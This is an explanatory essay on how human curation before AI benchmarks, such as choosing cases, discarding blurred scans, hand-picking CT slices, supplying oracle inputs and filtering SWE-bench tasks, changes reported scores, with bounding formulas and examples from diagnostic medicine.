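# Hidden human curation before AI benchmarks and how much it inflates scores

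## What people do before an AI system is tested

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. The items may be exam questions, photographs, software bugs or patients. Upstream curation is everything people do to the cases, inputs or task before the tested system receives them. They choose which cases to use, throw away blurred photographs, write down what a doctor saw, correct the records and settle on a question that has one right answer.

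Much of this preparation is necessary, and some of it makes a test fairer or harder, but readers can misinterpret the resulting score. If a system names the disease in 80 of 100 prepared pictures, its score of 80 per cent covers only the part of the job left after the preparation, and a clinic that buys the system may have nobody to do the rest.

### Models, agents and benchmarks

A model is the trained program at the centre of an AI system. Language models take in text and produce text; vision-language models also accept images. An agent is a model that works through many steps using tools such as a terminal or a browser. It needs a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control program that people build around the model. Many practitioners call this a "harness" instead, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) tries to define both words,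 which the field uses loosely. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, testing an agent means testing the model and the scaffold together, so part of an agent's score is due to the work of the engineers who wrote the scaffold.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarks to the 1960s, when buyers ran one standard program on several computers to decide which to purchase. It defines an AI benchmark as a dataset and a metric (a rule that turns many answers into one number) that a research community adopts as its common yardstick. It defines a task as a particular specification of a problem, as represented in the dataset, so anything the designers leave out of the dataset is also left out of the task.

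An end-to-end evaluation starts from the raw situation and ends with the result a user needs, with no human help in between. *Learning to Read Where to Look* (2026) describes a radiologist's whole job in reading a CT scan as going through hundreds of images, identifying the findings and dictating a report. Most tests of medical AI start partway through this process and stop before the end.

### One scan, from the scanner to the question

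In a hypothetical case, a technician runs a chest CT scan on a 61-year-old woman who has been coughing for six weeks. The scan produces a stack of cross-sectional images called slices. Two years later, a research team searches the hospital's archive for benchmark material.

The team building a test first decides which patients to include. It might include a woman whose biopsy proved that a small lump in her lung was cancer, but leave out a man with a faint shadow that nobody ever explained, because there would be no answer to grade against. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) accepted only cases with a single unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could derive from the image, and excluded those with a broad range of possible diagnoses. Other teams draw on teaching archives, where an editor has already chosen the clear examples. *Consensus-Level and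 Cluster-Adjusted Evaluation of a Large Language Model for Diagnostic Extraction*, which used 23 such cases, acknowledges that they may overrepresent "textbook" presentations.

Next, the team chooses the image. The woman coughed during her first scan and blurred it, so the team uses the repeat that the technician took. In *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018) built VQA-RAD, a widely known test, from 315 images. They included only images that were sharp enough to show individual structures and had no arrows or circles.

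Next, someone chooses which slices of the scan to use. Glöckler and Ropinski (2026) observe in *XGLASS* that datasets usually represent a CT or MRI scan by single relevant slices that experts extracted by hand. The median chest scan in the collection they used had 269 slices. Our invented team's radiologist picks the slice where the lump is largest and adjusts the brightness so that lung tissue shows well. A team can also use a mechanical rule. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) took a slice every 5 millimetres and ignored the first and last tenth of each scan, which requires no knowledge of where the disease is.

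Choosing which images a model sees can change its score considerably. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on patients' histories paired with either images chosen by a radiologist or every frame of the scan. All eight models that could take the full set scored 5.3 to 31.4 per cent lower with it. Even the full set was partly curated, because a radiologist had chosen the brightness setting that best showed each patient's disease. Glöckler and Ropinski got a similar result when software selected the images. Using 30 preselected slices instead of all of them raised F1, a measure that balances missed findings against false alarms, by 11.3 points.

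On heart MRI, however, *CardioLens* (2026) found that diagnosis scores changed only modestly for most models across three ways of selecting slices, including random selection. In *CHD-Bench*, Krishnan P, Vasu and colleagues (2026) gave 22 viewing tools to Google's Gemini 4 Argon so that it could choose its own views by scrolling through heart scans, rotating them and cutting into them. Its F1 rose by 4 to 20 points over static views. This likely differs from Wu's result because Wu's radiologists picked slices they judged informative for each patient, whereas a fixed set of views may miss the defect.

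The team now adds a line of description: "Woman, 61, former smoker, six weeks of cough." A doctor asked the questions behind this description and left out her sore knee. In many studies, a written description replaces the image entirely. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* reviewed 109 studies that tested language models on radiology cases and found that 54 supplied no images.

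The next step is writing the questions, and their wording affects how much the model has to find for itself. A model asked "What is the lump in the right lung?" doesn't have to search for the lump, as it would if asked "What is the diagnosis?" The trainee doctors who wrote the VQA-RAD questions saw captions that listed some of the findings, and Lau and colleagues told them to write questions that could be answered from the image alone and had only one correct answer. About half of the answers are "yes" or "no". *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) went further and used a program to generate its questions from a single disease label per image.

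Last, the team writes four answer options. A model that sees nothing in the picture now has a one-in-four chance of guessing the right answer, and the options don't include asking for a repeat scan because the image is blurred. A model that picks "lung cancer" gets full marks, but the test doesn't show whether it would have found the lump among the other slices.

### Six kinds of preparation

The woman's scan passed through most of the kinds of upstream curation that occur in AI testing generally:

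- People choose the cases, as when the team kept her and dropped the man with the unexplained shadow.
- They discard bad inputs, such as the blurred first scan.
- They describe what they perceive, so that the system receives a sentence about a cough or a written account of an image.
- They clean data and supply facts. Here that meant the brightness setting; in a business task it might mean repairing a spreadsheet and explaining what its columns mean.
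- They complete the instructions, by saying what to look for and what form the answer must take.
- They divide the job. The radiologist found the right slice and left only the naming of the disease to the model. For an agent, a person may split a long project into steps, or hand over the correct result of one step so that the agent can begin the next.

These categories overlap, since picking a slice is also a way of choosing an input, and the curation can raise or lower a score. Datta and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *Benchmarking is Broken* that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, kept only questions that five chosen models had all failed. The critics object that this penalises those five models and makes any newcomer look better than it is.

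### Why designers do it

A test item that nobody could solve doesn't measure ability. Anthropic advises that two experts should independently agree on whether an answer passes, and its guide cites Terminal-Bench, a test for agents that work at a command line, to show what can happen otherwise. Some tasks required a script but didn't specify where to save it, while the grading program checked only one location, so a competent agent could fail by saving its script somewhere else. Anthropic also says that when a strong model fails a task in all of many attempts, the task is usually broken.

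Grading is the other constraint. A program can check multiple-choice answers instantly and consistently, but a free-text diagnosis needs an expert reader or a second model that experts have calibrated. Test builders also limit the inputs for practical reasons. Wu and colleagues excluded teaching cases with more than 16 images to keep the computation feasible. Lau and colleagues, who built VQA-RAD with 60 hours of specialists' time, knew that real scans come in stacks, but they used one image per question for simplicity and so that others could compare results with existing tests.

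Medical teams must also protect patients' privacy. Wu and colleagues removed the identifying tags from their hospital's files, then redacted any remaining identifying details by hand.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a principled defence of curation, treating it as a form of rigour that compensates for how little anyone can guarantee about a system's behaviour outside the test. This seems right within limits. A controlled test isolates one ability, and a designer who wants to know whether a model can recognise a tumour has good reason to show it an image of one. But it is a mistake to report the result as evidence that the model can read a whole scan.

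### When curation is hidden

Curation can be hidden in two ways. The first is that nobody reports it. For example, the number of blurred scans a team rejected may be recorded only in a spreadsheet on someone's laptop. Checklists can miss this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, warns that a benchmark can get a high mark for complete documentation even if it leaves out information that exists only in records of the process.

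In the second, the paper reports the curation, but people who quote the score leave it out. Lau and colleagues state all their selection rules. A headline such as "AI answers 60 per cent of radiology questions" would include none of them. Raji and colleagues give a real example of a claim that went beyond what the test showed. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its language model DeBERTa had beaten human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English-language tasks, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

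People often confuse curation with two other problems that inflate scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) defines contamination as test items, or paraphrases and translations of them, appearing in a model's training data. The model may then remember the answer. Curation can inflate scores even when the model has not memorised the answer, because a new, secret question can still come with a hand-picked slice. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes that scores can also rise without any memorisation, through cleaner benchmarks, better prompts, stronger scaffolds or updated graders.

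The other problem is that people pick the system's best outputs after it has answered. One common measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds half the time on a task will succeed at least once in three independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. That figure is misleading unless users can tell which attempt worked without someone else finding it for them. A company can also publish only the tests on which its model did well, which Wohnig and colleagues call selective reporting.

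### Construct validity

Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the ability its users say it measures. A scan-reading test has low construct validity if it never requires the test-taker to search a scan.

Raji and colleagues compare AI's best-known benchmarks to a museum that Grover visits in a 1974 Sesame Street book. The museum claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms are arbitrary, one holds only carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a finite dataset cannot represent "visual understanding" or "language understanding" any more than those rooms can represent the world. In ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, objects tend to be in the middle of the picture, though in ordinary scenes they often are not. The makers of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor,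 gathered 30 task proposals from colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds: licensing, awkward formats, and whether existing systems still had room to improve. The position paper, built on two main case studies, establishes that people shaped these tests for convenience, but it does not measure how this affected scores.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how common such problems are. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They cut these to 522 with the help of a small language model, and 29 experts then read these, leaving 445 benchmarks. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Readily available datasets supplied all the items in 12.3 per cent and some of the items in another 27.0 per cent. Most papers, 78.2 per cent,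 defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent offered evidence that the test measured what it was meant to, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

In one of their examples, curation can enter a test unintentionally. AIME is an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses those problems also has easy numbers, and a good score on it would not predict performance on problems with larger numbers.

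The review has limits, most of which its authors state. It covers conference papers, so it misses tests that companies build and publish themselves. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate. The review counts design choices but runs no models, so it cannot show how much any choice changes scores.

For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If tests of "reasoning" and tests of "knowledge" measured different abilities, two reasoning tests should rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. In some cases, tests that shared a format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than tests that shared a subject, which suggests that the scores partly reflect the designer's choice of question format. Desai and colleagues also had to curate.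 They left out every benchmark that needed human graders, so that they could automate the scoring, and every one that took more than a single exchange, to save computing.

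## How to calculate what the preparation adds to a score

When people remove cases from a test, the effect on the score depends on how many they removed and how the system would have done on them. Call the share of cases they kept *k*, the system's accuracy on the kept cases *A*, and its accuracy on the removed cases *R*. Then

accuracy on all cases = *kA* + (1 − *k*)*R*

The published score is *A*. Subtracting the accuracy on all cases from it gives the inflation:

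inflation = (1 − *k*)(*A* − *R*)

Suppose a team collects 1,000 photographs of moles and discards 200 because they are blurred. A system classifies 720 of the remaining 800 correctly, so the team publishes a score of 90 per cent. If the system would have classified 80 of the blurred ones correctly (*R* = 0.4), its accuracy on the whole collection is 800 out of 1,000, or 80 per cent, which means that discarding the blurred photographs added ten percentage points to the score.

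If nobody runs the system on the discarded photographs, *R* is unknown, but it must be between 0 and 1. The system already has 720 correct answers and could have gained up to 200 more, so the true figure is between 72 and 92 per cent. The upper end is above the published score because the discarded photographs might have been easy for the system. The width of this range is always 1 − *k*, the share of cases discarded. A team that discards 2 per cent of its cases can mostly ignore the problem, but discarding half leaves a range 50 points wide.

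Testing a sample of the discards is enough to narrow the range. If the team runs 50 of the 200 blurred photographs and the system gets 20 right, *R* is about 0.4, with a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way. Only a fifth of the collection was blurred, so the overall score is uncertain by less than 3 points either way and lies between about 77 and 83 per cent.

The inflation is zero when *A* = *R*, as it would be on average if the team had discarded photographs at random. It is negative when people tend to keep the harder cases. If a team keeps the 200 hardest of 1,000 questions, a system might get 30 per cent of those right when it would have got 90 per cent of the rest right. Its accuracy on all 1,000 would then be 78 per cent, so the published score is 48 points too low. The filter behind Humanity's Last Exam also lowered scores.

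The formula works for any score that is an average over cases, but not for F1, which isn't one. It also needs a right answer for the removed cases, and sometimes there is none. In *Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care*, Camacho-García-Formentí, Baylón-Vázquez and colleagues (2025) found that glaucoma software was right for 86.5 per cent of patients with good enough images and 76.7 per cent of those without, but another fifth of the patients had no expert measurement to grade the software against.

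### Unusable results in medical tests

Medical researchers faced this problem long before anyone tested language models. They usually report a diagnostic test's results in a two-by-two table. The rows are for positive and negative results, and the columns are for patients with and without the disease, according to a more reliable reference test. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it who test negative. A blurred scan fits in neither row, and many researchers leave it out.

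The alternative is a table with a third row for unusable results, together with an intention-to-diagnose analysis, which counts every patient tested. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the usual rule, which is to count an unusable result as a missed case if the patient is ill and as a false alarm if the patient is healthy. Evans, Pennello and colleagues, in *Intention-to-diagnose and distinct research foci in diagnostic accuracy studies*, compare this to the intention-to-treat principle in drug trials, under which researchers count patients in their assigned group even if they stopped taking the drug.

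In a 2012 BMJ paper, Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey measured how leaving out unusable scans affects the reported accuracy of CT scans of the heart's arteries, which doctors use to find narrowed vessels. Of 120 eligible studies, only 26, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail to calculate accuracy both with and without the unusable scans. Sensitivity was 98.2 per cent with those scans left out and 92.7 per cent with them counted as errors. The positive likelihood ratio, which compares how often ill and healthy patients test positive, fell from 9.1 to 4.4, so a positive scan was only about half as informative as the usual calculation suggested. The paper became the basis of a doctoral thesis by Schütz (2013), *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*.

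Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, objected that this is too harsh. They reanalysed the same 26 studies with a different statistical model, which is why their figures differ slightly, and compared four ways of counting an unusable scan:

| Treatment of unusable scans | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
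|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 98.0 | 87.4 |
| Count them all as positive | 98.1 | 75.9 |
| Count them all as negative | 91.7 | 89.0 |
| Count them all as errors (intention to diagnose) | 91.7 | 76.2 |

Their argument depends on why the scans were unusable. Leaving out the failed scans gives the right sensitivity and specificity if they were no more likely than the others to miss the disease in ill patients or to raise a false alarm in healthy ones. In simulations where a tenth of results went missing in this way, the intention-to-diagnose figures were about 12 per cent too low.

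When the filter formula is applied separately to ill and healthy patients, leaving out the unusable scans assumes that *R* = *A*, and intention to diagnose sets *R* = 0. The simulations can't show which is closer to the truth for heart scans, because Ma and colleagues built the first assumption into them. That assumption looks doubtful here, because unusable scans are especially common where calcium has built up in the vessels, and a doctor forced to interpret such a scan would probably make more mistakes than usual. But *R* = 0 is also extreme, and *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, which uses the same rule, calls it a worst-case scenario. The two methods can fairly be read as giving the ends of a plausible range.

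That range can be wide when many results are unusable. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* examined 285 vessels in candidates for heart-valve replacement, and 78 were unreadable. Accuracy was 87 per cent without those vessels and 66 per cent with them.

Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues argue in *Diagnostic accuracy studies* that the right method depends on what happens to the patient next. Their example is a study of CT scans for bladder cancer, in which five of 747 scans failed for technical reasons unrelated to the disease. The researchers could reasonably drop those five. Another 111 scans, or 15 per cent, were valid but neither clearly positive nor clearly negative, and repeating them wouldn't help. The test was right 99 per cent of the time when these 111 scans were excluded, but gave a correct answer for 84 per cent when they were included in the total. The filter formula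 gives the same 84 per cent for *k* = 0.85, *A* = 0.99 and *R* = 0.

In practice, though, a doctor who can't rule out cancer has to investigate further, so Shinkins and colleagues count the unclear scans as positive. The share of positive results that were correct then falls from 99 to 58 per cent. They also found that only 35 per cent of 1,156 diagnostic studies explicitly reported their unusable and unclear results. Readers of the other studies can't even calculate the bounds, because they don't know *k*.

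### Jobs with several stages

People can also inflate a score by doing part of the job themselves. Suppose an agent has to find some sales records, clean them, analyse them, draw charts and write a report, and it gets each stage right 90 per cent of the time. If its failures at different stages are independent, it completes the whole job 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the time. If people find and clean the records, only three stages remain and the agent's success rate rises to 0.9³, or 73 per cent, so the preparation adds 14 percentage points to its score.

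However, the stages may not fail independently. Some companies' records are so messy that an agent will struggle at every stage, while others cause no trouble. For example, an agent might attempt 100 five-stage jobs and go wrong on ten of them at each stage. If the same ten jobs go wrong every time, the other 90 succeed. If every failure falls on a different job, 50 jobs fail. The same stage accuracies can therefore give an overall score anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9.

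The number of points the human help adds varies just as much. When people do two of the stages, accuracy on the whole job can range from 0.7 to 0.9. The help adds nothing if the failures all fall on the same ten jobs, because those jobs still go wrong later, and it adds 20 points if the failures never overlap. Finding out which case applies requires running the whole job, because the stage accuracies alone aren't enough to tell.

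Even these bounds assume that each stage works as well within the job as it did when tested separately. An agent that notices a bad file during the analysis and goes back to fetch the right one can score above the upper bound. But I expect that errors will usually compound, because a stage tested on clean input has to work with whatever the previous stage produced.

*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) shows how far errors can compound in a question-answering system with two stages. The first stage searched about five million Wikipedia articles and returned five, and the second picked out the words that answered the question. Chen and colleagues tested it on SQuAD, whose questions people wrote while looking at a particular Wikipedia paragraph. Given that paragraph, the second stage answered 69.5 per cent of the questions correctly. The search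 stage returned at least one article containing the answer's wording for 77.8 per cent of the questions.

The whole system scored 27.1 per cent. It should have scored about 54 per cent if the stages were independent, and 47 even if their failures had overlapped as little as possible. The second stage scored 69.5 per cent when it was given a single correct paragraph, but in the whole system it had to find the answer in five full articles with many plausible sentences. The search figure was also too high, because an article can contain the answer by chance. One question asks how many provinces the Ottoman Empire had in the 17th century, and the answer, 32, could easily appear in an article that has nothing to do with provinces.

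### Measuring one stage with an oracle

An ablation repeats a test with one component removed or replaced, to measure what that component contributed. In an oracle ablation, researchers replace one stage's output with a correct result, called an oracle input, and keep everything else the same. The change in the score measures how much the system loses by doing that stage itself.

In the 2017 experiment, the system scored 69.5 per cent when given the right paragraph, 49.4 per cent when given only the right article, and 27.1 per cent when it had to search all of Wikipedia. Having to find the paragraph within the article therefore lowered the score by about 20 points, and having to find the article lowered it by another 22.

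The supplied paragraph saved the program a search, but it also clarified the questions. Chen and colleagues attribute a large part of the drop to questions that can be ambiguous to anyone who hasn't seen the paragraph. The people who wrote them had the answer in front of them and had no reason to spell out the context. Users asking their own questions would probably word them differently, so the 42-point gap partly reflects how people wrote the test questions.

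Newer models read much better, but the same experiment still produced a large gap in 2025. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 830 hard research questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 93.49 per cent of the questions correctly when it received the relevant documents. When it had to search for them, it answered 14.58 per cent correctly with a keyword search tool and 35.42 per cent with a better search tool.

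The oracle also hid most of the difference between models. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, scored 83.25 per cent with the documents supplied, ten points behind GPT-4.1. With the better search tool it scored 10.36 per cent, 25 points behind. It averaged fewer than one search per question, which a test that supplied the documents could not have shown.

The filter formula also applies to the preparation of the oracle. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking that the documents supported the answers. The original test had 1,266 questions, and the team dropped those for which it couldn't assemble the evidence, so *k* is 0.66. The best searching agent, using GPT-5, scored 70.12 per cent on the remaining questions. Its accuracy on the original set could be anywhere from 46 to 80 per cent, because its results on the dropped questions are unknown.

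Search has improved greatly since then. *AtlasNav* (2026) reports 92.05 per cent on the same benchmark for an agent that does its own searching, close to what GPT-4.1 scored when given the documents. The agent uses a newer model, so some of the gain may come from better reading rather than better search. But *MExAS* (2026), which asks agents to find every relevant document in a collection, found that having to search a large collection still harmed their results.

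The gain a stage shows in an oracle ablation depends on how well the other stages work. In the five-stage example, with independent failures, making one stage perfect raises the score from 0.59 to 0.66. If people have already made the other four perfect, the same improvement raises it from 0.90 to 1.00.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) measured how much human corrections improved a program that wrote captions for photographs. One component listed the objects and activities in the picture, a second turned the list into possible captions without seeing the picture, and a third chose the best caption. The researchers paid online workers to correct each component's output, fed the corrections back into the program, and asked other workers to judge the captions. Without corrections, the workers judged 57.8 per cent of the captions satisfactory. Correcting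 only the first component's output raised this to 68.0 per cent, only the second's to 59.3 per cent, and only the third's to 73.6 per cent. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9 per cent.

The program's designers had expected the first component to matter most. Some corrections made captions worse. The first component wrongly listed a computer in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, and workers removed the error. The second component rated a bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person. Correcting one stage's output can therefore lower a score if people built the later stages around that stage's usual mistakes.

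### Scores with help and without it

An oracle ablation produces one score for the system when someone supplies the right paragraph, picks the slice or cleans the records, and another when nobody does. A hospital whose radiologists already select slices for other reasons may care more about the first score, while a clinic with no radiologist needs the second. Evans and colleagues similarly distinguish "pragmatic" from "explanatory" accuracy in diagnostic tests, and argue that the choice between them determines which results researchers should include.

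The two scores can rank systems differently. *iOSWorld* (2026) tested agents on phone tasks, first with screenshots alone and then with an added structured text description of the screen. Software produces this description, not people, but it is still help that an agent may lack on a real phone. With it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 47. With screenshots alone, Opus scored 26 per cent and Sonnet 29. Sonnet's three-point lead may be chance, but Opus no longer had the five-point lead it held with the description.

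## Choosing which cases enter the test

ImageNet's makers used search engines and photo sites such as Flickr to collect many more pictures than they kept. They paid online workers to pick out the pictures that really contained, say, a goldfish, and kept those that a large majority picked. Some filtering was unavoidable because many search results had little to do with the search. But the makers still had to decide how obvious a goldfish had to be, and that decision affects every model's score.

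In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured how much the choice of images matters by rebuilding the test set. They took new photographs from Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the original images, and showed them to workers in grids of 48, with instructions close to the original ones. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the researchers calculated its selection frequency, the share of workers who accepted its label. They then assembled three test sets from the same pool, each with ten images for each of 1,000 classes, and ran the same models on all three.

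| Rule for choosing the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Take images that at least 70 per cent of workers accepted | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Take the ten images per class that most workers accepted | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of rule changed average accuracy by about 14 points. That is roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks the researchers tested, excluding AlexNet (the 2012 network that started the deep-learning boom) and a few others of similar accuracy. Wrong labels don't explain the differences, because the researchers checked all three sets by hand and removed mistakes.

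The drop of 11.8 points was puzzling because the new set had been matched to the original images' average selection frequency of 0.71 and so should have been no harder. The best model fell from 83 to 72 per cent. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder in some way that the matching had missed. If the cause had been years of tuning models to the old test, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the old ones.

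Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching, because a selection frequency from ten workers is a noisy measurement. They compare the problem to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The record of these coins matches that of two-headed coins, but ten more flips of each would almost certainly turn up tails. Similarly, if eight of ten workers accepted each of two photographs, one from Flickr and one from ImageNet, the Flickr result is more likely to be due to luck, because someone had already filtered the ImageNet photographs for quality.

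In a simplified model, they show that matching on noisy measurements produces a new set of mixed quality. If *n* workers judge each image, a share *n*/(*n* + *α* + *β*) of the set has the intended quality and the rest resembles unfiltered Flickr images. Here *α* and *β* describe how quality varies in the Flickr pool. With both set to 2, as in their illustration, ten workers leave 4/14 of the set, or 29 per cent, effectively unfiltered. Forty workers would leave 9 per cent.

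So they had 40 workers judge each image. On average, workers accepted the original photographs 85.2 per cent of the time and the supposedly matched ones 80.7 per cent. Adjusting for that difference cut the drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7, and a statistical correction for the noise that remained with 40 workers cut it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. A different correction left 4.6, so the exact figure depends on the method. Either way, image selection looks more important, because a gap of less than five points in acceptance accounted for about eight points of accuracy.

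### Spectrum bias in medicine

Doctors had already seen diagnostic tests look good on easy cases. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why so many tests that seemed promising at first had turned out to be worthless. One cause was that researchers had tried them on too narrow a range of patients, which later writers named spectrum bias. It arises most easily when a study compares people who are plainly ill with people who are plainly well and leaves out everyone a doctor would be unsure about.

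A medical test makes most of its mistakes on people close to the line between ill and well. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, give the example of a pregnancy test tried out at an antenatal clinic. Nearly everyone there is either well into a pregnancy or a friend who came along, so the test looks excellent. In the wider community, women who conceived last week would also take the test, and it could miss their pregnancies.

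They also give the example of an invented test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from the orthopaedic clinic, and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97 per cent each. Another study, of the same test in the general population, finds a sensitivity of 72 per cent and a specificity of 92 per cent. If a tenth of a family doctor's patients with coughs and colds have a bacterial infection, a patient who tests positive has a 78 per cent chance of infection by the clinic study's figures, but only 50 per cent by the general-population figures. A doctor relying on the clinic study would prescribe antibiotics to many patients who don't need them.

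According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, one review of 184 studies found that recruiting the ill and the healthy separately exaggerated a test's performance threefold. Another found that picking patients, instead of taking everyone who arrived, exaggerated it by 50 per cent. Both figures refer to a ratio of odds, not to percentage points. When emergency doctors used ultrasound to look for blood clots in the legs of consecutive patients, sensitivity was 70 per cent, compared with the 100 per cent reported earlier by studies that didn't take consecutive patients.

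Medical AI datasets have the same problem. *State of abdominal CT datasets* found spectrum bias in 52 per cent of the collections it assessed, and *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that vendors' test sets may contain too many X-rays with obvious disease. But easier comparisons don't always produce higher scores. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, programs that looked for dying bone in the hip should have found it easier to tell patients from healthy people than from people with other hip diseases. Yet their pooled sensitivity was 89 per cent against healthy people and 95 per cent against people with other hip diseases, and specificity was also slightly higher against the diseased group. This is weak evidence against the general rule, because only four studies used the diseased comparison group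 and they differed from the other eight in more than their controls. Still, it suggests that nobody should assume the size of the bias, or even its direction, without measuring it.

### The SWE-bench Verified filter

SWE-bench tests whether coding agents can fix real software. Each task comes from an issue (a bug report or change request) that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. A program then grades the agent's changes by running tests the agent never sees, including those the developers wrote for their own fix.

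OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) argues that many SWE-bench tasks were unfair. In one, a user of the scikit-learn library noticed that a function ignored one of its settings and asked whether he was missing something. The developers had decided to retire the setting, and the hidden test passes only if the code gives a warning in the exact words they had agreed on in a discussion the agent can't see. An agent that reasonably read the complaint as a request to make the setting work would fail.

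OpenAI hired 93 developers with Python experience to check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Each applicant first had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how badly the description left out necessary information and how likely the hidden tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either question, or if someone flagged another serious problem. This removed 68.3 per cent of the tasks.

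The rule was deliberately strict. If each developer wrongly rejected one sound task in ten, independently of the others, the rule would remove 27 per cent of the sound tasks. OpenAI accepted such losses to be more confident in the tasks that remained. From these it took as many as it could that would need more than an hour's work, then filled the remaining places at random to reach 500.

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, solved 33.2 per cent of the new set with the best open-source scaffold, compared with 16 per cent of the original. OpenAI attributes the difference to the original test, which it says underestimated what models could do because it counted impossible tasks as failures.

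The filtered set had a larger share of easy tasks, but this does not appear to be the only reason scores rose. The developers had estimated that 77.8 per cent of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, compared with more than 90 per cent of the filtered set. OpenAI compared scores within each band of estimated difficulty, because a filter that only changed the mix of easy and hard tasks would leave those scores the same. Scores within the bands appeared to stay the same for SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset that its makers had designed to be easier. With the new filter they rose, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which contained most of the tasks.

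This is good evidence that the filter did more than change the mix of easy and hard tasks, but it can't show that the discarded tasks were all impossible. OpenAI asked the developers to estimate how long a solution would take *assuming the task had no problems*. A vague request that took two hours to understand and ten minutes to code would therefore count as a ten-minute task. Removing solvable requests like that would also raise the score among tasks rated easy.

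Vague requests are a normal part of an engineer's work. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) consider the filter necessary but say it leaves a biased sample in which the issues are clearly written and the solutions are unambiguous. They add that some of the discarded issues might have been solvable with more context. An engineer given the scikit-learn complaint could ask the project's maintainers what they wanted. An agent taking the benchmark could not, so a wrong guess is weak evidence about its coding ability. Discarding the task avoids penalizing the agent for that guess, but the benchmark then no longer tests the work of finding out what the request means.

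The developers flagged 38.3 per cent of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1 per cent for tests that might reject good work. OpenAI discarded 68.3 per cent in total, so it can have discarded no more than about 7 per cent for vagueness alone. Most of the vague tasks were therefore also flagged for their tests. But the two problems are often the same fault. A test looks unfair because the description never mentioned what it checks, and in an ordinary job one question to a colleague could clear up both.

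The filter formula gives a rough estimate of how GPT-4o did on the discarded tasks, a figure that OpenAI's announcement doesn't report. With *k* = 0.317, *A* = 0.332 and an overall accuracy of 0.16,

0.16 = 0.317 × 0.332 + 0.683*R*

so *R* is about 0.08. The formula assumes that the 500 tasks represent everything that survived, and they weren't a random draw, since OpenAI favoured the long ones. But about 539 tasks survived, so it left out only some 39. If GPT-4o would have solved every one of those, *R* would be about 6 per cent, and if it would have solved none, about 9. OpenAI also released new software for running the tests along with the filtered set. If some of the rise came from that software, *R* was higher than this.

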